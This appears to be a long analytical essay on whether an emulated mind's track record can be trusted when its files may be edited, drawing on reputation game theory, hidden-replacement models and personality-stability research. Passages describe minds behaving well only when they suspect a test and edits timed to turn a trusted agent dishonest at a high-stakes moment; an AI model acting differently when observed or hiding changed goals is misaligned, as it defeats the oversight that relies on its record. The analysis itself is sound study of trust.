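# Self-modification, memory editing and the track record of an emulated mind

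## What a track record tells others, and what changes when the mind is software

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Nobody has done it for a human, but people who write about the idea have worked out in some detail how such minds might live and do business. One problem they run into is how anyone would know which of these minds to trust. Humans usually decide whether to trust someone by looking at what that person has done before.

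Suppose an accountant became an emulation twenty years ago and has kept clients' books ever since, and auditors have never found anything wrong. If she were a biological human, a firm considering her for its payroll would treat that record as strong evidence, because someone who has been honest for two decades seldom becomes a thief overnight. But she is a set of files on a computer, and somebody with access to them, perhaps the accountant herself, could have changed how much she cares about other people's money last night. This morning she would have the same name, voice, client list and twenty clean audits, but the audits would be evidence of the character she had before the change.

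### Emulations, copies and records

An emulated mind, or emulation, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It would reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for trust because clients most need an accountant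 to be honest in situations that nobody foresaw, and an imitation of her past behaviour gives little assurance about those situations.

Building an emulation might not require much understanding of the person. The economist Robin Hanson compares the process to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works if she knows the language it is written in. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) also supposes that emulations would have extra connections through which an operator could cheaply read out the state of the brain and write it back in. Those connections would make backups and travel by data link possible, and would also let someone edit the emulation's mind.

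A copy is a second running emulation that starts from the same state as the first. The two have the same memories and habits at the moment of copying, but their experiences differ from then on. A snapshot is a stored record of an emulation's complete state at one moment, from which an operator can restart it. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to save a snapshot at least every five minutes of their experienced time.

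A track record is the observed history of what a mind did, as available to those who must decide whether to trust it. Reputation is what others expect of the mind based on that record. Clients may form a false expectation of the accountant even if every line of the accountant's record is true.

Copying makes it less clear whose record it is. If the accountant makes a thousand copies of herself, each remembers the same twenty years. In the 1994 essay, Hanson asks which copies society should punish for a crime that one of them commits, and he suggests that large numbers of standardized workers might have an advantage in building a reputation. His later book develops this into the "clan", all the copies of one original human, who share a name and a reputation with employers. A client who has dealt with one member of a clan has learned something about the rest, as long as they stay similar. That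 inference fails for any member who is edited individually, and for every copy made from an edited template.

### How far brain emulation has come

Human emulation remains a distant prospect. In a September 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world worked directly on brain emulation. No one had simultaneously recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses measured about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The best complete maps are of flies. On 3 September 2026 Google Research announced a map of the male fruit fly's entire central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* puts the map at over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Hobbyists soon wired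 it up to video games, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The start-up Eon Systems had claimed an uploaded fly in March 2026. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article on that claim in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the standard model of the fly brain takes only the wiring and the number of contacts from the map, and that researchers predicted or assumed everything else. Work on larger brains has so far produced simulations. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes how researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons. A Stanford project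 of November 2026 will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain running on a computer is plausible within a few decades.

### Prediction and discipline

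Reputation has two uses. The first is to help others predict what someone will do from a disposition they cannot observe. The firm cannot see how much the accountant cares about honesty, but it can find out what she did when theft would have been easy, infer her disposition from those acts, and predict what she will do with the payroll. It would learn a good deal from twenty years in which she had access to clients' cash and faced surprise audits she could not have seen coming, but very little from twenty years without access. The prediction works only if she still has the disposition that produced her past conduct.

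A track record also provides discipline, because its owner has something to lose. The accountant's good name brings her clients, and one proven theft would end it, so even a person with no scruples might keep honest books for twenty years. For discipline to work, clients have to recognise her, remember what she did and tell others. She has to expect a future in which their opinion matters, and care about that future. Economists have formal models in which prediction and discipline operate together, but either can exist without the other. On the day before she retires, the accountant has little left to lose, so a client who leaves her alone with the cash is relying on prediction. A stranger who has put down a large deposit has no record in the town, so whoever hires him is relying on discipline.

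Discipline also makes the record harder to read. If the accountant has behaved well because she was afraid of losing clients, her conduct is poor evidence of what she would do once the fear was gone. Hanson describes an extreme version. He expects emulations to agree to occasional tests inside simulated settings that they cannot tell from reality, so an emulation that finds itself in an unusual situation will suspect a test and behave with particular loyalty. An employer may be quite content with that. However, an outsider who reads the resulting record as proof of a loyal character could be mistaking caution for loyalty. (Hanson derives the behaviour from standard social science, and there are no emulations on which to check it.)

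A track record helps others predict how someone will act unobserved, and it gives her a reputation to protect. An edit can undermine one of these functions without affecting the other. If an edit removes only an emulated accountant's scruples, her record no longer predicts what she would do unobserved, but she may keep honest books for as long as the audits continue because she still has a name and an income to protect. If the edit instead removes only her concern for her own future, the threat of losing clients no longer deters her, and they have to rely on her conscience to protect the payroll.

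A copy with a short life is in much the same position without any edit. Hanson expects emulations to do most of their work as "spurs", copies made for a task and then retired or ended when the working day is over. A spur with an hour left has no career of its own to protect. Its clan's career restrains it only if it cares what happens to the clan, so the employer is again relying on the spur's disposition.

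Discipline also depends on prediction. Clients pay more for a good record because they think it forecasts good work. If they decided that the records of emulations forecast nothing, they would offer every emulated accountant the same fee, and a clean history would no longer be worth protecting. Courts and contracts could still punish a thief who was caught, but the possibility of hidden edits would have removed one reason for honesty, even for emulations that nobody had ever edited.

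### Why some people expect emulations to be safer

This could matter far beyond payrolls, because some researchers see emulation, or close imitation of the brain, as a safer route to very capable artificial minds than building AI systems from scratch. Their case rests largely on familiarity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar conditions and can cooperate. It argues that evolution has shaped the brain to put strong constraints on behaviour, and that people have long experience of dealing with minds of this kind. A system designed from scratch might pursue goals that no human has ever had, whereas an emulated accountant would want money and the good opinion of her colleagues, which are motives her clients already know.

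*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research but accepts that an emulation would be, in a sense, an aligned or mostly aligned AGI, a machine with general human-level ability and goals that roughly fit human ones. It also warns that an uploaded person would be cut off from humanity and very powerful, through fast and self-modified thinking. It defines an emulation as something that behaves truly as a human, and expressly allows it to modify itself. An emulation that meets this definition could therefore start with roughly human goals and later change them.

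The same tension arises in choosing whom to emulate. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy argue in *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) that an emulation would begin with the donor's memories, personality traits and values, so the first donor needs to be selected carefully. They propose volunteers between 21 and 65 who have long been content with their lives and who care more about other people's welfare than about power. They also suggest a training period, based on the selection of the first American astronauts, in which the selectors would get to know each candidate. This approach judges an emulation by the track record of a human being. Yet they also think it likely that the emulation would quickly evolve, or that someone would modify it, until it was superintelligent. They treat this as a reason to choose well, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the choice would last, because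 screening the donor's values does not control what an editor later replaces them with.

Mineault and colleagues themselves raise one objection to the safety case, which is that humans are not very safe. They note that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce all of that. They prefer to identify particular good properties, such as the capacity to cooperate, and copy those. But someone deciding whether to trust a given emulation can manage a fault they know about. A client who knows that her accountant is vain can allow for the vanity, but she can't allow for a fault that appeared last week without notice.

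An emulation might also differ from its donor from the first day, even if nobody edits it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an assessment from 2026, notes that most current brain models leave out the rules by which a brain changes as it learns. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably still be coherent, but the assessment predicts that its emotions and personality would drift from the original's, much as a person's do on long-term medication. This prediction is an analogy from the effects of drugs, genes and lost sleep, and nobody can yet test it on an emulation. If it holds, the donor's record would be a doubtful guide to the emulation, and observers would have to start a new record.

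Another gap in the familiarity argument is that a scan would capture a person's brain but not the society that may help keep them honest. Mineault and colleagues credit human cooperation partly to the brain, but they also mention societies that promote good conduct and discourage harm. If people behave well mostly because of their character, an emulation would keep that character until somebody changed it. But if they behave well largely because neighbours know them and remember what they did, an emulation would be only as trustworthy as the arrangements for recognising and remembering emulations. Most people's honesty presumably depends on both, in proportions that vary from person to person.

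Those arrangements might be weaker or stronger than the human ones. In 1994 Hanson thought that emulations would need better ways to trust one another, because an emulated face may be under more conscious control and so give fewer signs of deceit. In his later book he is more hopeful. He expects emulations to be able to verify whom they are dealing with, to save recordings of their lives and to want reliable records of who is a copy of whom. Courts could also consult archived copies to establish what somebody knew and intended. Discipline could then be tighter than in any human town. But a recording of what the accountant did, or a record of whom she descends from, would not reveal last night's edit unless it also logged changes to her files.

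### The argument in steps

The worry about the accountant can be set out as a short argument:

1. A track record predicts conduct because the dispositions behind it persist.
2. An emulation's dispositions could change quickly and cheaply, through direct intervention in the software.
3. The people who rely on the record cannot see such a change.
4. An emulation's record is therefore worth less, as a guide to its future conduct, than a human's record of the same length and quality.
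5. If others could verify that nobody had modified the emulation, its record would regain the value that it had lost.

The first premise is only partly true, because circumstances and fear of discovery also explain why people act as they do, and human dispositions sometimes change too. That is why the fourth step makes a comparison. The second premise can be disputed on technical grounds. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood to allow more than a limited set of tweaks. The third premise could fail if edits left traces in the emulation's behaviour or in the hardware operator's logs, or if the emulation announced them.

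The value the record loses in the fourth step depends on how likely an edit is. A client will hardly adjust her estimate of the accountant if she believes that one emulation in a million changes its values in a given year, but she will adjust it a great deal if she believes that one in five does. Even an accountant who has never been altered would lose business, so she would have a motive to prove that she is unaltered.

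Such proof might help less than the fifth premise claims, for two reasons. First, an emulation that learns is always changing, so an inspector could not simply compare this morning's files with yesterday's and reject any difference. The upper end of the scale on which Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models includes learning over years and connections that grow and disappear. Second, even a perfect check would only make the record as reliable as it was to begin with. If the accountant had kept honest books for twenty years purely from fear of losing her clients, she would pass the inspection, but the payroll would still be at risk on the day she decided to retire.

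## How reputation works when the disposition behind it can change

Since the early 1980s economists have modelled reputation as inferring someone's character from their conduct. The standard models assume that character stays the same, which an emulation's clients cannot take for granted. A smaller group of models allows the person behind a name to change without notice. Economists developed these models with firms, managers and governments in mind, but the models can also be used to work out how much a clean record is worth when its owner may have changed. Surprisingly, they also imply that a little hidden change can make people behave better.

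### Learning about a fixed type

David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published the founding papers on reputation in 1982. Both papers deal with a puzzle about a chain store that faces a known number of would-be competitors, one after another. Common sense suggests that the store would fight the early ones to frighten off the rest. But the store has no reason to fight the last competitor, because nobody is left to frighten. The second-to-last competitor can work this out and has nothing to fear either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Both papers solve the puzzle by supposing a small chance that the store is of a kind that always fights. Competitors then have a reason to stay away, and an ordinary store has a reason to fight early on so that they take it for a fighter.

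In such models, a person's "type" is the lasting disposition that others cannot see but try to infer from conduct. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), illustrates the idea with a firm that serves a series of customers. Their game fits the accountant with small changes. In each period, a new client decides how much access to give her, and she decides whether to do honest work. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is the client's.

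| | Client gives full access | Client gives limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant works honestly | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Accountant cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating earns the accountant one unit more whatever the client does. The client benefits from giving her full access only if the chance of honest work is above one half. If the two met only once, the accountant would cheat and the client would limit her access. Each would get one unit, though both would prefer honest work with full access.

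Suppose everyone knows that she is an ordinary person with these payoffs. Then twenty years of honesty give a client no particular reason to expect another, because the game ahead is the same as it was on the first day. Clients could still keep her honest by threatening to withdraw access after any lapse, but that is only one of many ways the game could go.

The outcome changes if there is even a small chance that the accountant is a "commitment type", someone who always works honestly, even when that is against her interest. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 how strong this effect is. Suppose the first client puts the chance at one in a thousand. A client limits access only when she thinks the probability of honest work is at most one half. If she then sees honest work, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the accountant is a commitment type, because it divides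 the old probability by the probability of honest work. Nine doublings take one in a thousand past one half. An ordinary accountant who copies the committed one will therefore go through at most nine periods of limited access before every client gives her full access. If she is patient enough, her average payoff comes close to 2.

The theorem guarantees that someone who behaves well will be treated well, whatever her reasons, so clients may never find out whether she is committed to behaving well or only imitating someone who is.

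Whether clients keep dealing with her also matters. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' own actions affect the chance that the relationship ends for good. In these games, a reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose actions others observe perfectly, although it regains its full value under certain conditions. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found something similar in 2003, in a model that the survey describes. A good adviser sometimes has to recommend the expensive treatment that a bad adviser always recommends. To avoid looking bad, she starts recommending the cheap one even when it is wrong. Clients foresee this and never hire her. Emulated accountants could face a similar problem if clients feared edits so much that they stopped hiring, because those clients would never see the conduct that might reassure them.

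### A worked example with hidden replacement

A hidden replacement is an unobserved change of type while the name and the record stay the same. In the simplest model, at the end of each period the accountant has a probability r of losing their current type and getting a new one drawn from the original pool. The new type may be the same as the old one. Clients know r but do not observe the draw.

Suppose that half the pool is trustworthy and always works honestly. The other half are opportunists, who behave well half the time, at random. Clients see every act. Let p be the probability, just before an act, that the accountant is trustworthy. If she then works honestly, Bayes' rule raises p to

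p / (p + ½(1 − p)) = 2p / (1 + p).

Clients must also allow for a redraw before her next act. With probability 1 − r nothing happens, and with probability r she is trustworthy only half the time. So

next p = (1 − r) · 2p / (1 + p) + r/2.

This is a special case of the updating rule that Mailath and Samuelson use for changing types. If r is zero, each honest act doubles the odds in her favour. After ten such acts they are 1,024 to 1, and p approaches certainty. If r is above zero, p stops rising at the point where the lift from one more honest act exactly offsets the chance of a redraw. To find this point, set next p equal to p and multiply through by 1 + p. The result is a quadratic equation,

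p² − (1 − 3r/2)p − r/2 = 0,

whose positive solution is

p = ½ [1 − 3r/2 + √(1 − r + 9r²/4)].

The table gives the results for several values of r. The next-to-last column shows the chance that her next act is honest, which is higher than p because opportunists also act honestly half the time.

| Chance of redraw per period (r) | Trustworthy, after 5 honest acts | Trustworthy, after a very long perfect record | Next act honest, after a very long perfect record | No redraw in 20 periods |
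|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | about one in a million |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0% |

The last column is (1 − r)^k for k = 20, the chance that a type survives 20 periods without a redraw. At r = 0.1, this is about 12 percent. A perfect record over those periods raises the chance to roughly 28 percent, because an accountant who was trustworthy all along was more likely to produce such a record. A redraw has therefore probably taken place, but clients can still be 91 percent sure that she is trustworthy.

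They can be so confident because her latest acts are evidence about her current disposition. At r = 0.1, a redraw makes her an opportunist in about 5 percent of periods. Each honest act after that halves the probability that she is still an undetected opportunist from that redraw. Adding the probabilities for the last period, the one before it and so on gives 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., or about 10 percent. When r is small, the doubt that no record can remove is about equal to r.

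This also means that old entries soon stop counting. At r = 0.1, ten honest acts bring p to within a tenth of a percentage point of its ceiling, and a thousand more would add almost nothing. The accountant's twenty clean audits are then hardly stronger evidence than her last ten.

In the model, a lapse does less lasting damage when types can change. If r is zero, a single dishonest act proves that she is an opportunist, and nothing she does later can restore her reputation. At r = 0.1, the same act leaves her with a 5 percent chance of being trustworthy next time, because a redraw may have made her trustworthy. Four honest acts in a row then raise that chance above one half.

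These figures depend on the pool that new types are drawn from. If every redraw produced an opportunist, the ceiling would be 1 − 2r, which is 0.8 instead of 0.91 when r is 0.1. The figures also assume that clients know r. A client can learn a little about r from the accountant's own clean record, but would get a much better estimate from how often other emulations with good records went wrong.

### Why a fixed reputation wears out

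In the example, clients see every act and opportunists follow a fixed rule. In practice, audits miss things and opportunists adjust their conduct to what they can get away with, so a fixed type is less of an advantage than the example makes it seem.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player who is either a commitment type or an ordinary one, with the type fixed at the start. The others see only a noisy signal of what she does. Any signal can follow any action, but if she kept repeating one action, the frequencies of the signals would eventually reveal which one. The commitment type's action must also be one that an ordinary player would not choose in a single dealing, as with honest work in the accounting game. Under these assumptions they prove that, if the player is ordinary, the others almost certainly discover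 it in the long run, though she can pass as committed for a long time first.

The reason is that clients' opinions become harder to change as they grow more certain. Suppose an audit is twice as likely to come out clean after honest work as after cheating, and twice as likely to raise a query after cheating as after honest work. Clients who are 50 percent sure the accountant is honest will move to 67 percent after a clean audit and 33 percent after a query, so she has a lot to gain from honest work. But if they are already 99.9 percent sure, the same results move them only to 99.95 percent or 99.8 percent. A small lapse then barely affects her reputation, and she starts to allow herself some. Over the years the lapses leave a pattern in the audits, and clients learn from it that she is not reliably honest.

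Perfect monitoring prevents this decline, because a single lapse exposes the accountant at once. The decline is also consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which concerns her average payoff as calculated at the start. If she is patient, a distant decline has little effect on that average. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), the follow-up paper, covers the case in which the accountant cannot see what clients think of her. Cripps and colleagues had already suggested in the earlier paper that a model of lasting reputations needs some process that keeps renewing the uncertainty about types.

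### How change can keep people honest

Bengt Holmström studied such a process in a paper on managers, written in 1982 and reprinted in 1999. Neither the manager nor employers know how talented he is. Employers infer his talent from his results and set his pay accordingly, so he works harder than his present pay alone would justify, in the hope of seeming more talented. If his talent is fixed, employers eventually become certain of it and the extra effort disappears. But if his talent keeps changing, they can never be certain, so he still has a reason to impress them.

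Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, apply a similar idea to firms. Competent firms can choose high or low effort, while inept firms can only manage low effort. Customers receive noisy signals and pay more when they expect better work. Occasionally a firm leaves and another takes over its reputation without customers noticing. Competent firms work hard to avoid being mistaken for inept ones. Mailath and Samuelson look for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on customers' current opinion of the firm, which rules out coordinated boycotts. If replacements happen and high effort costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard. In the simplest version without replacements, competent firms never work hard in the only pure-strategy equilibrium of this kind.

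The worked example shows why. Suppose again that a clean audit is twice as likely after honest work, and that an accountant's reputation is as high as it can go. At r = 0.1, another clean audit keeps clients' opinion of her at 0.91, but a query lowers it to 0.79. That gap gives her a reason to be careful. Without redraws, the gap keeps shrinking as clients grow more certain. It was only 0.0015 in the earlier case, where they were 99.9 percent certain.

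However, more frequent change can also weaken discipline, because she is less likely to still be there to enjoy the reward. Multiplying the gap by the chance that she escapes a redraw gives about 0.014 at r = 0.01, 0.10 at r = 0.1, 0.08 at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 1. Discipline in this example is strongest when change is possible but not too common. The calculation assumes that she cares only about rewards she receives while her type is unchanged. An emulation that also cared what happened to its successor would have a stronger reason to behave.

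Hidden change does not guarantee steady good conduct. Phelan (2001), in *Public Trust and Government Betrayal*, models governments that betray the public's trust erratically and regain it only gradually. In the version that Mailath and Samuelson adapt to their own game, customers see every action, and a newly drawn player may be committed or opportunistic. As long as customers put the probability of a committed type at one half or less, the opportunist mixes good and bad conduct so that they face an even chance of good service. If they put it at 5 percent, she behaves well about 47 percent of the time. At 40 percent, this falls to about 17 percent, and above one half she always cheats. After a betrayal, she has to rebuild trust from near its lowest level. The possibility of replacement therefore gives an opportunist a reason to rebuild trust, but also lets her exploit that trust once she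 has rebuilt it.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, derive a minimum payoff for a patient player when unobserved replacements occur with a small probability each period. Observation may be perfect or noisy, and every new type comes from the original pool. The minimum holds after any history, including a bad one. In the accounting game, suppose that clients see every act, that half the pool is committed to honest work, and that the accountant values income one period away at 99.9 percent of income now. If the replacement probability r is 0.01, the formula guarantees an ordinary accountant an average of about 1.96 out of 2. The guarantee falls to about 1.69 at r = 0.1 and to nothing at r = 0.5. She may do better than the guarantee in each case.

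The guarantee survives a bad history because a replacement is always possible, so clients can never rule out that she has become committed. For it to reach the full 2, replacements must become rare and the player very patient, but the chance of replacement must not shrink too quickly compared with her impatience. According to the paper, these conditions hold when dealings are very frequent. An emulation that serves clients many times a day might meet them, provided it is rarely edited.

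For the emulated accountant, these results weaken one part of the pessimistic case. If clients thought she might occasionally be edited, they would keep checking whether she was still reliable, and she would have a reason to keep showing them that she was. But all of these models depend on today's conduct being evidence of tomorrow's disposition. If her disposition could be completely redrawn before every dealing, good conduct today would not improve what clients expect of her tomorrow.

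### Names that outlive their owners

The sale of a business name is the closest existing case of a record that stays in use after its owner changes. When a restaurant is sold and keeps its sign, diners may go on trusting a cook who has left. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, where owners differ in how good they are and customers cannot see when ownership changes. In the model, there is always an active market for names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names. If there were, customers would trust a good name completely, which would give bad owners a strong reason to buy one too.

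*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) confirms that better owners cannot set themselves apart through the names they buy. Reputations and the prices of names still rise after a success and fall after a failure, so a name retains some information even though its owner may be new. In the 2000 working-paper version of *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. Inept firms find it more profitable to buy a low one, or to buy a high one and run it down, so an excellent record can attract inept buyers.

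When names can be sold, reputation is better at disciplining owners than at predicting how they will behave. An accountant who can sell her name when she retires has a reason to protect its reputation until her last day. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, finds that a market for names gives young and old owners equally strong incentives to work hard, but good reputations still don't separate good owners from bad.

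Other economists are less optimistic. Filipovich (2000) examined several model economies with a finite number of overlapping generations and imperfectly informed buyers. Trade in names did not make people better off in any of them, and it could make them worse off. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that good producers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire but may earn less from their reputations while they work. The lower earnings seem reasonable, because customers who know that names change hands will pay less for any name, including one that its original owner still holds.

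The analogy with an edited emulation works well for the customer, because in both cases the name stays the same and someone else may be in charge. It is weaker for the seller. A restaurant owner is careful because she can sell her name. An accountant who edits herself passes her record to her later self without being paid for it, so she has a comparable reason for care only if she values what the later self will earn. The change may also be harder to detect in the accountant. A new cook may not know the old recipes, but an edited accountant could keep all her skills and memories and lose only her scruples, so her ordinary work would look the same to clients as before.

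### A change that someone chooses

So far, each change has happened at a random time. An edit could be different, because somebody may choose when to make it and what the new type will be.

The survey by Mailath and Samuelson includes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn (2012) in which the owner has some choice over the firm's quality. Quality is redrawn from time to time, and the more the firm has been investing, the more likely the new draw is to be good. Customers see neither the quality nor the investment, only occasional news, and the results depend on what that news reveals. If the only informative news is a breakthrough that proves high quality, a firm may invest while its reputation is low and stop once it is high. Its quality is then most likely to decline when customers think best of it. If the only informative news is a breakdown that proves low quality, a firm with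 a good reputation may keep investing to protect it, and stop investing if it collapses. Audits that find either nothing or a theft resemble the breakdown case, which is somewhat encouraging for the accountant's clients.

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) includes self-change in a model of reputation for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for clients. It defines an agent's reputation as the probability that the market assigns to each possible type, given the agent's history. The agent's next type depends on its present type and its own actions, some of which are private, and the agent has information about itself that the market lacks. The paper presents these private changes as self-improvement with a partly random outcome, but the same equation would apply to a private change that made the agent less reliable.

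Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's firm can influence a redraw but cannot choose its date. An emulation might be able to do both, and choosing the date can greatly increase the possible loss, because a cheat gains most from a good name when most is at stake. Suppose an accountant handles twenty dealings, nineteen worth 1 unit each and one worth 100, and somebody edits her into a thief for a single dealing and then restores her from a snapshot. If the timing is random, the average amount at risk is 119 divided by 20, or about 6 units. If the editor picks the largest dealing, the amount at risk is 100 units, about seventeen times as much for the same number of edits.

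A well-timed edit also removes the protection behind the figure of 0.91. In the worked example, an opportunist who arrives at a random time usually has to act several times before anything important happens, and each act is a chance to catch her. An edit made the night before an important transaction leaves no such chance. Suppose that one emulated accountant in five will undergo such an edit and that all of them work honestly until then. On the day of the transaction, the chance that any one of them is still trustworthy is 80 percent, whether she has a clean record of one year or twenty. Nobody can use the record to identify the accountants who will be edited, because they behave exactly like the others until that night.

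A human swindler can also wait for a large enough opportunity, and the standard models allow for that. But he is already dishonest while he waits, and a long interview or an unguarded remark might reveal it. An emulated accountant who will be edited later can be sincerely honest until the night before, so no earlier test of her character would find anything wrong. She may not even know about the edit if someone else is planning it. Clients could limit the damage by splitting large dealings into small ones, so that no single night would offer enough gain to make an edit worthwhile.

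### How far dispositions need to persist

The argument about the accountant assumed that dispositions persist. In the models, how much they need to persist depends on how often clients see what she does. At r = 0.1, clients who observe every act can be 91 percent sure of an accountant with a long perfect record. If they saw only every fifth act, the chance of at least one redraw between observations would be about 41 percent, and they could be only 68 percent sure of her. So people who watch closely can still make useful forecasts when a disposition changes fairly often, while people who rarely look may not be able to, even when it changes more slowly.

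In the models of Holmström and of Mailath and Samuelson, people work hard partly because their dispositions might not last, and clients benefit from this without being sure whom they are dealing with. A lasting disposition may therefore matter less to a client who only needs honest books under regular audit than to one who has to leave the accountant alone with the payroll.

The worked example also assumes that the chance of a change in disposition does not depend on what is at stake. This is nearly true of a human accountant, because her character usually changes slowly and she cannot arrange for it to change on a particular night. For an emulation, the rate and timing of changes would depend on who can access its files and what editing them can do.

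## Editing personality and values

Someone with access to the emulated accountant's files could edit her personality or her values. A personality edit directly changes her habitual reactions, such as how easily she takes offence or how much risk she accepts, while a value edit directly changes what she ultimately cares about. Each kind of edit would make a different part of her track record unreliable.

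### Bolder or indifferent

Suppose an edit makes the accountant bolder. She still wants her clients to prosper and would still be ashamed to steal from them. But she now defends a tax claim she would once have dropped, takes on a client too big for her to handle, and signs off accounts after one check instead of three.

Now suppose the edit leaves her temperament alone but removes her concern for her clients. She is as cautious and polite as ever, and she still checks everything three times, because mistakes would cost her fees. But she no longer has any reason to protect a client when she gains nothing by it.

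| Forecast from her record | After an edit for boldness | After an edit for indifference to clients |
|---|---|---|
| She answers letters promptly and politely | Probably holds | Holds |
| She avoids doubtful tax schemes | Fails | Holds while a scheme could cost her money |
| She reports an error that only she has noticed | Holds | Fails unless someone else is likely to find it |
| She leaves the payroll alone when nobody can check | Probably holds | Fails |

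Clients would probably notice the bolder accountant within weeks, because boldness affects almost everything she does, and they could then use her recent work to judge what to expect from her. Indifference could stay hidden for years. Suppose her future business is worth 500 units to her, and a theft has a one-in-ten chance of discovery. She then loses 50 units on average by stealing, so if she cares only about money, she steals only when she can take more than 50. If one dealing in a thousand gives her that chance, she behaves exactly as she did before the edit in the other 999.

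The client learns nothing about the edit from those 999 dealings, because both versions of the accountant are honest in small dealings. Watching more of them would not change her estimate. In the previous section's replacement model, by contrast, each honest act was evidence that the mind was not an opportunist.

Personality edits and value edits overlap. An accountant who no longer feels uncomfortable at other people's distress has lost only a way of reacting, but she may come to treat her clients much as an indifferent accountant would. A bolder accountant may also worry less about audits, so concern for her reputation does less to keep her disciplined.

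They also differ in how likely the edited person is to want them undone. The bolder accountant still wants to keep her clients, so if they start leaving she has a reason to ask for her old caution back. The indifferent accountant would see nothing to repair. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman expect that electronic interventions could directly reprogram the goals of digital minds. They warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of such a change and then be unwilling to reverse it, because the new motives are self-protecting.

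### How slowly human character changes

Rank-order stability is one measure of how well human traits persist. It is the correlation between people's scores on a trait at one date and their scores on it later. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to the others, and 0 if the first ranking doesn't help predict the second. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 3,217 correlations from 152 studies and adjusted them to a common interval of 6.7 years. For each estimate, the last column of the table gives the chance that someone who starts in the upper half is still there at the later date, which is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π for a correlation ρ, assuming scores follow a normal distribution.

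| Stage of life | Correlation over 6.7 years | Chance that someone in the upper half is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 60% |
| College years | 0.54 | 68% |
| Age 30 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Ages 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 77% |

Later work put the plateau in personality stability at a younger age. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues with stability data on 178,503 people, found little increase after age 25. Stability may fall again in old age. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022), by Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, found such a decline and traced it to changes in health.

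Forecasts are better over short intervals. The psychology blog Replication Index (2019) reports one-year correlations above 0.9 in a large German household panel. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the average correlation was 0.68 between the first and third years, 0.69 between the third and sixth, and 0.56 over the whole course. If traits changed only through random redraws, as in the replacement model, the whole-course correlation would be the product of the two shorter ones, about 0.47. It may be higher because part of a person's character hardly changes. Questionnaire errors could also explain the difference, because they lower the whole-course correlation once but the product twice, through each of the shorter correlations.

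The same model gives a rough estimate of r, the chance of a redraw, for humans. If all change between ages 50 and 70 came through redraws, a correlation of 0.74 over 6.7 years would mean an r of about 4 percent a year. Even that is too high, because measurement error lowers the correlation. At this rate, a client who sees a human accountant's work every month has little to fear from changes in the accountant's character.

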